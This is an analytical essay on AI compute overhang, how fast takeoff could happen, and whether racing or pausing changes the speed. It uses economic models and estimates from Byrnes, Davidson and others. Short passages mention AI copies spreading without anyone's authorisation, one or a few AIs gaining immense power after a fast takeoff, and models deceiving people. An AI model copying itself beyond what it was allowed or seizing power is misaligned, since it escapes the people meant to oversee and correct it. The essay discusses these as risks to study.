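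Byrnes argues that a company with human-level AI would get the chips anyway, because it could pay more than anybody else. Suppose each instance needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, and customers pay $50 an hour for its work. An instance would then occupy 2.5 H100s, which together rent for about $7 an hour, and each H100 would earn $20 an hour. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at least a million H100-equivalents three months earlier, so each one was bringing in at most about $3.40 an hour, and the newcomer could outbid even Anthropic several times over.

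The company could then use its profits to rent more chips. SemiAnalysis says that contracts of three months or more typically require a 25% prepayment, which on a one-year contract is three months' rent. After paying its own rent, each H100 in the example would earn enough in a month to cover the deposit on two more. Capacity would triple every month, and a company that started with 1,000 H100s would have 16 million in about nine months.

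This calculation is generous to Byrnes in two ways. It leaves out the rise in chip prices as the company bought them up, and it assumes that by the ninth month customers would find $2.8 trillion of work a year for 6.4 million instances and trust them to do it. The argument also depends on how much computation a brain does. If a brain does 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, an instance would cost as much to run as it earned. Above that, the company could outbid others for chips only for work worth more than $50 an hour. Carlsmith's range goes up to 10^17 FLOP/s.

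Anthropic's growth in 2026 is a useful comparison because its product had suddenly become much more valuable while chips were in short supply. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing capacity was set to double between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. A company that doubled its capacity every quarter would need three and a half years to grow from 1,000 H100s to 16 million, though a small company can usually grow faster than a large one.

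In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. Stewart Hunter and Taylor had expected competition to prevent a company from using other companies' chips. The deal, which also covers part of a second site, is worth up to $15 billion a year. It shows that a rival will rent out its chips when it has more than it can use profitably. A rival that expected the customer to put it out of business might refuse, but it would give up a great deal of money, and the customer could rent from another company instead.

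A government that controlled the AI would be more likely to keep it on its own machines, though Byrnes thinks other developers would catch up within months. Copies might also spread through theft or without anyone's authorisation, and contracts and prices would then matter much less.

Byrnes doesn't expect an orderly rollout of human-level workers. If training is cheap, the developer won't need revenue to pay for it, and its engineers will gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. He thinks superintelligence might arrive while the developer is still testing. The chips would then run something much more capable than the human-level instances counted in the simple division, and the bidding would start later but probably go faster.

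### A timeline

The table covers a developer that starts with 1,000 H100s, keeps its method secret and rents more chips until it has 16 million. It excludes any time the developer chooses to spend testing the system before release, which Byrnes thinks would add months at best.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Making the program efficient | No delay, because researchers did it before the algorithm attracted attention | 3 to 6 years, Byrnes's 2021 guess |
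| Training the first instance | 2 weeks, Byrnes's 2025 guess | 9 months, for two runs at AlphaStar's pace |
| Copying it to another data centre | 80 seconds, for 100 gigabytes | 22 hours, for 100 terabytes |
| Renting most of the chips | 9 months, if capacity triples every month | 3.5 years, if it doubles every quarter |
| Total | About 10 months | 7 to 10 years |

If the method became public, the big chip owners could train their own instances and run them on the chips they already control. This would take a few weeks if the other steps went as quickly as the fast estimates assume.

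## What millions of brain-equivalents would add to research and output

If the AI chips running in mid-2026 achieved 40% of their rated speed, they could sustain about ten million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or a thousand for every employee of the leading AI developers. AI research would speed up by less than a thousandfold, because researchers also need other resources, mostly computing power for experiments. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of experiments stayed the same, research might go 2 or 32 times as fast, depending on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

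### A thousand times the workers

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is the input that stays fixed (machines in a factory, experiments in a laboratory) and Y is output. Each is set to 1 at today's level, and the coefficients of one half give the two inputs equal weight. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

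If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and a thousand times the labour gives about 500 times the output. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of K × L, known as Cobb-Douglas, and output rises about 32-fold. Below 0, output has a ceiling. At ρ = −0.5, for example, 1,000^−0.5 is about 0.03, the average of that and 1 is 0.516, and 0.516^−2 is 3.8, so output rises 3.8-fold. More labour could not raise it beyond 4-fold. At ρ = −1, output about doubles. This is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, which would still take half as long as before if the thinking took no time.

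Many papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1 and none if it is 1 or more.

Another problem for AI research is that the researchers would run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses all its chips for experiments today, but could instead use them all to run the equivalent of a thousand times its present staff. The best split of chips between researchers and experiments depends on ρ.

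| ρ | Output with 1,000 times the labour and the same experiments | Best share of chips for running researchers | Output when researchers and experiments share the chips | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32-fold | 50% | 16-fold | None |
| −0.2 | 10-fold | 24% | 6.2-fold | 32-fold |
| −0.5 | 3.8-fold | 9% | 3.0-fold | 4-fold |
| −1 | 2.0-fold | 3% | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |

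Dean's forecast that a leading developer will spend 6% of its computing capacity on running AI researchers falls between the last two rows.

The ceiling also depends on the equal weights, which imply that laboratories are now equally short of researchers and chips. If experiments had a weight of only a tenth, the ceiling at ρ = −0.5 would be 100-fold instead of 4-fold.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

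In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Davidson's model of takeoff, which uses functions of this kind for software research, chip research and the wider economy. The model centers on effective compute, which is the quality of AI software multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

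If AI did nothing to help, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and takeoff would last eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the research shortened it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

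In most of the runs that finished within a year, human-level AI was easy to train. The largest training run then used only a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could close much of the gap by spending more on existing chips. This is also an overhang, but for training.

The model covers only AI that reaches human level through steady improvement of present methods. It leaves out data as an input and the delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson manually added the possibility of sudden progress, and his estimates give about a 10% chance of a takeoff lasting under four months.

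### Whether research pays for itself

A ceiling on output is one reason research might not keep speeding up. Another is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first.

Economists measure this with the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Progress then accelerates without new chips if the return is above one, because each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if the return is below one. Forethought calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

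Published estimates fall on both sides of one, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 4. Davidson has since written that this work assumed ρ = 0, which he now thinks is probably a bit too high.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from better chips and bigger training runs as well as from software. If software accounts for half of recent progress, it would have to improve more than 6 times as fast as now to compress three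 years into one, and more than 20 times as fast to compress ten.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Epoch AI raised the objection about experiments by citing a study of American manufacturing that put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. This gives a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed. Davidson reported in Forethought's reply that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2-fold and 100-fold. These estimates come from other industries, using data in which the amount of labour per unit of capital typically varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data.

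Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, computing and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and a larger resulting increase in computing per employee implies that computing can more easily replace staff. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, far above the range in which there is a ceiling.

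But the models that laboratories experiment on have also grown, so a test near the size of the latest model now takes more computing. When Whitfill and Wu measured research computing by how many such tests it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking cannot make up for missing experiments at all, and an explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

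The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although the calculation is meant to test whether that number matters. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

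A different way of calculating the price of computing lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Unlike 2.58, 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, though Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar. The ceiling would be high, about 300-fold with equal weights.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided estimating σ. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human staff and training compute stayed fixed, and found that this depends on the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they set at one because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is the gain in capability from more efficient software, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combination of many benchmarks,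 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is how much an extra point of capability adds to research effort, on which they found almost no direct evidence.

The product exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported being four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% a point, less than the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

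Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold gain, which would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. They also expect the effect of each point to grow as AI takes on more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

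Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to counting researchers as if they were interchangeable. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divided research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In his model, if people still had to do half the work, unlimited AI labour could make research at most about six times as fast. If they had to do a tenth of it, the limit would be about 370 times. (Both figures use his central value for σ, 0.61.)

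Acceleration therefore requires AI to take over tasks quickly and its running costs to fall quickly. Tadepalli estimated the rate of task takeover from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. He calculated a return of 3.45 for task takeover and 1.07 for efficiency, with one as the threshold for each. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

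An algorithm that could do everything a person can would leave no tasks that only people can do, so only the efficiency condition would remain, and it held in 56% of the simulations. But those figures come from the history of language models. If a brain-like algorithm arrived already close to the best that chips can do, the number of instances would stop growing soon after the chips were full, and further progress would require making each instance more able. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing for experiments and training, so it doesn't cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

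### Why AI researchers might do better than the formula

Historical estimates of ρ describe what happens when a company hires more people of the same kind, but AI instances could also think faster. Speed matters because people working in parallel repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. If these losses were so large that a thousandfold increase in staff did only the work of a 32-fold increase, the Cobb-Douglas gain would shrink from 32-fold to less than 6-fold. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Ten thousand instances at a hundred times human speed would lose less to duplication and waiting than a million at human speed, though their experiments would take just as long.

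*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that writing, printing and digital networks let people build on each other's results instead of repeating the work, and that progress can accelerate when these gains outweigh the rising effort each discovery takes. AI instances would save even more time by passing what they learn directly to each other, if merging what separate copies learn turns out to work.

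A developer could also copy its best researcher instead of an average one. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its top employee. The median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but they suggest that counting average brains could understate the effect.

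Davidson's strongest point is that a fixed supply of computing power can support more experiments if each one needs less of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many tests of the same kind on the same chips. Better researchers would also choose their tests more carefully and stop failing ones early. A sceptic can answer that only tests near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a persuasive argument that such tests are not indispensable. It is a weaker argument against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly in the same years and may have made up for the decline in large tests.

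He also gives a toy example in which enough AI instances do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking completely replaces computing. This would not save computing when the instances run on chips, because they would use far more of it than the experiment itself.

Davidson concluded that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. At those values, limited computing power would hardly slow software progress at first, but it could stop that progress after software had improved by a few powers of ten. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

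A brain-like algorithm would probably need smaller experiments than language models do. If an instance had to learn for 30 years, a full training run would take as much computing as running 30 AI researchers for a year. A developer that split its chips evenly between researchers and training could therefore do one full run a year for every 30 researchers, however much computation a brain needs. With five million researchers, that is about 170,000 runs a year. If training took a thousand times as much computing, which Cotra considered possible, it would be about 170, and the five million would spend most of their time preparing tests that few of them could run. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that the people looking for such an algorithm now work with toy models, so they already need little computing.

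The findings on scale suggest the opposite. If an improvement helps only in very large training runs, as many past improvements in language models have, extra researchers will soon have better algorithms but too few chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme version of this case, capability stops rising until somebody builds more computing capacity.

### The rest of the economy

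Outside research, ten million instances would add only a little over 1% to the world's labour, even working around the clock. Davidson estimates that about half of the world's output goes to workers, so giving labour and capital equal weights is a reasonable start here too. If the instances were average workers, and the number of factories, vehicles and buildings stayed the same, output would rise by about 0.6%.

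Even if the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the lowest figure, running its equivalents on AI chips would not transform output in this way. The same chips could then run a billion instances, enough to more than double the world's labour. Output would rise about 48% in the Cobb-Douglas case and 43% at ρ = −0.5, but only if the instances could do manual work, which would require robots that nobody has built.

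Larger gains would have to come from the instances' inventions, which people would still have to build and test. A new drug needs trials on patients, and a new chip needs a factory. Adding computing capacity also means building data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

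Businesses have also been slow to benefit from the AI they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to avoid much of this delay, because nobody would have to adapt it to each job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would do the same. That would remove the wait for software, but somebody would still have to make the robots.

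Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat an acceleration in AI research separately from one in the economy. AI might improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but slowly at work whose results take months to judge. Progress in AI research could also come in spurts. If training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other step.

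### When the count implies a fast takeoff

If a research workforce a thousand times larger shares its chips with its experiments, the ρ values in the table imply that ten years of software progress at today's pace would take about seven and a half months at ρ = 0, a year and seven months at −0.2, more than three years at −0.5 and more than five at −1. These estimates leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lengthen the times, and the extra researchers that better software would allow, which would shorten them. If the return to research is above one, the second effect is larger until progress approaches the ceiling.

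Ten million brain-equivalents would therefore produce a fast takeoff in AI research if ρ is close to zero, the return to research is above one, and the instances are at least as good as the people they join. The condition on ρ is the hardest to meet with language models, because their developers test ideas on ever larger systems. It is much easier to meet if training takes about as much computing as a human childhood, and most of Byrnes's disagreement with his critics is about whether it does. His argument does not require a return above one, because he thinks a small human team could finish the work.

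A fast takeoff in the wider economy would also need robots, factories and power stations to multiply within months, and none of the models of AI research gives a reason to expect that.

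## Whether building AI sooner keeps the overhang small

The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it will be about 16 times as large in three years and about 100 times as large in five. If today's chips could run ten million instances of an algorithm, the stock in five years could run about a billion. Some people conclude that it would be safer to find such an algorithm soon.

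Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in February 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines, meaning that human-level AI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff. He argued that shorter timelines would make coordination easier and would probably slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people time to learn how to make AI safe and to adapt to it.

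The world's stock of AI chips may take longer than five years to grow a hundredfold. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale makes the wait for new hardware about a year longer. OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030 at its recent pace, but longer waits would delay that to about 2035. If growth in the world's stock slowed in the same way, a hundredfold increase would take about ten years.

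### What the argument assumes

Altman's reasoning works best if training the first human-level AI takes nearly as much computing power as anyone can afford, and improving it takes still more. As the journalist Garrison Lovely explains in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, the supply of chips would then limit the speed of takeoff. If the system arrives later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, its makers can scale it up at once.

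Hadshar and Lintz argue in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that the overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later. They also think a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, presumably because researchers will then have powerful systems to study, so it makes sense to give up some time before takeoff to get more time during it.

One reader objected, in the discussion under *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, that very short timelines could mean a larger overhang. If human-level AI arrived before developers had spent as much as they could on computing, they could scale it up quickly by spending more. This was a good objection in 2023, but it is weaker now that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching 1% of the world's economic output, because spending that large can't be multiplied many more times. The race to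 build AI has used up much of the room to spend by greatly increasing the number of AI chips in the world.

### Chips bought in the race

Chip makers sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023 combined. By mid-2026 the total was about 32 million, 20 times as many. The release of ChatGPT set off much of the buying. Racing to build AI can therefore make it arrive sooner and still leave it with more chips to run on.

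Suppose that without a race the stock of AI chips would double every year and the algorithm would arrive in five years. The stock would then be 32 times today's size. If a race raised the stock's growth to 2.5-fold a year and brought the algorithm forward by one year, the stock would be 39 times today's size when the algorithm arrived. The race would have to bring the algorithm forward by about 15 months to leave a smaller overhang.

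Altman has also worked to increase the supply of chips. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from the United Arab Emirates and other investors to build more of them. Lovely calculated that even 1% of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said the plan invalidated OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy. Lovely later added that OpenAI had signed computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the same history and calls Altman's argument an excuse. This history is a good reason to doubt that the argument ever guided OpenAI's decisions, but Altman could still be right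 about overhang.

In the discussion of Lovely's post, one of the chip plan's defenders argued that developers would use each new cluster as soon as it was ready and learn from what went wrong, so progress would be continuous. A critic answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, very powerful AI would arrive sooner, but takeoff would be extremely fast. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on, AI would arrive later, but takeoff would be no faster than before. By this argument, the speed of takeoff depends on whether something scarce is holding AI back, and anyone who thinks it is chips should want to speed up everything except chips.

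Another defender, who works on accelerators, said the new chips would suit large language models and would probably run a very different algorithm badly. That might well include a brain-like algorithm. But the critic pointed out that a big expansion of chip manufacturing would still add to the number of chips flexible enough to run a new algorithm.

### If the overhang is already large

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says the argument for building AI sooner to keep the overhang small is influential, but he thinks it comes too late. If one gaming card can run a human-level mind, he argues, the overhang is already large.

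Whether he is right depends on how much computation a mind needs. The table compares his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s with a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s, on chips that can together sustain about 10^22 FLOP/s today and 100 times as much in five years. The last two columns use the formula for combining researchers and experiments, in which ρ measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Both columns are based on the assumptions that the instances work around the clock alongside the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI developers, and that the number of experiments stays at today's level.

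| Computation per instance | When | Instances | Speed of AI research, ρ = −0.5 | Speed of AI research, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | Now | 100 million | 4.0 times today's | 200 times |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | In five years | 10 billion | 4.0 times | 2,000 times |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Now | 10,000 | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | In five years | 1 million | 3.6 times | 20 times |

If matching a human brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, Altman has a point that building AI sooner keeps the overhang small. AI running on today's chips would roughly double the speed of research, and people would have some time to react. After a five-year wait, the first instances would speed up research 3.6-fold or 20-fold.

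At 10^14 FLOP/s per brain equivalent, building AI sooner gains little. If ρ is −0.5, today's chips would already bring research to its ceiling of four times the present speed, so more chips would make no difference. If ρ is 0, waiting would make research another ten times faster, but today's chips would already speed it up 200-fold, enough to fit ten years of progress into 18 days.

Outside research, by contrast, even on Byrnes's figure a delay could greatly increase how much work AI does, at least where the work needs only a computer. A hundred million instances would work as many hours as 420 million people, or 12% of the world's workforce, while ten billion would work 12 times as many hours as the whole workforce.

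In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares challenge the 10^18 case too. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. An AI that at first took up much of the world's hardware might find algorithms and chip designs that soon made room for a thousand faster AIs. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise the table's count from 10,000 to ten million on the same chips. Building AI sooner also wouldn't help much if training takes far more computing power than running a copy, because the machines that trained it could run many copies as soon as training finished.

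### Overhang from a pause

A pause in training would create the other kind of overhang. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI that governments then lift completely. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train far larger systems as soon as it ended. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would increase the chance of a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AIs gain immense power.

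*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a pause does less good than it seems to, because developers make up some of the lost time afterwards. The second is that a pause does more harm than good. The first is easy to believe, but the second requires the rapid catch-up after the pause to be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of what people learned during it.

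A reply to the essay estimated the size of the sprint by supposing that Nvidia released three new generations of gaming card during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power at the end of the pause. That is far too high, because the computing power a dollar buys has recently grown about 30% a year, which comes to 2.2 times as much after three years. Most of the danger would come from the 16-fold growth in the stock, since a developer with enough money could rent chips that other people had bought during the pause.

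How far a developer would catch up after a pause is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities. If a developer that normally triples its training runs every year stops for a year, it might start again with a run three times as large as its last, or it might resume where it left off, creating no overhang but losing a year to its rivals. The outcome would probably be somewhere in between. The more fully a developer can catch up, the less of its lead it loses by pausing, but the more overhang it creates.

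Heninger looked for other technologies that had caught up quickly after a pause and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause. That is a real difference, so the lack of precedents is only moderately reassuring.

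In the comments on Heninger's post, another reader offered the 1922 Washington limits on the great powers' navies as a comparison. The United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaty. Limits on AI might erode in similar ways, which would release the overhang over several years instead of all at once.

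The size of the overhang depends a lot on what governments limit. Suppose they capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, an example from the discussion of Lovely's post. About 32,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the chips sold by mid-2026, could do such a run in three months at 40% of peak speed. If the stock of chips grew a hundredfold while the cap stayed in place, anyone with 1% of it could do a run 1,000 times the size of the cap in three months.

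A limit on chip sales would slow the growth of the stock. If chip makers kept selling 33 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what they will sell in 2026 at the recent growth rate, the stock would be six times as large after five years instead of 100 times. A pause on training would not have that effect, because companies would still buy chips to run the models they have. It could reduce purchases somewhat, since the leading developers use part of their chips for training.

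### The calls to slow down in 2026

By August 2026, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the leading developers had more or less paused, though without a formal agreement. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what AI can do. Altman agreed.

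Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have used overhang as a public argument for building AI sooner since Altman did in 2023. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei said he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in serious ways. Altman's agreement is also less of a reversal than it looks, because his 2023 essay said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced ones might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grew.

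In September, *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) used the word "overhang" in a different sense. It suggested that a slower pace would suit the leading developers commercially, because it would give them time to reduce overhangs "caused by model advancement".

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels. The stock of chips would grow 2.5-fold to 6-fold in that time. Under Altman's old argument, that growth is the drawback of delay, and it is small compared with the ten-thousandfold gap between the table's two estimates of computation per instance. The drawback may be smaller still, because The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want to halt training, so developers would go on using much of the new capacity as it arrived.

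Ynet's *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו* reports that the Philadelphia index of chip companies fell by more than 4% after the calls to slow AI development. This suggests that investors expect slower development to mean fewer chips, while Altman's argument depends on the opposite. But one fall in share prices is weak evidence about how many chips factories will make. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* describes better models and wider use as the two drivers of demand for computing power, and a slowdown threatens only the first. Invesco expected demand to keep growing and doubted that developers would slow down much.

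The chip limits that Amodei supports are aimed at China. Since demand for AI chips exceeds supply, the chips that China could not buy would mostly go to other customers, and the world total would hardly change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also proposed, in a follow-up essay, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such a limit could slow takeoff no matter how many chips existed. It would do less in Byrnes's scenario, where a small team of people makes most of the improvements.
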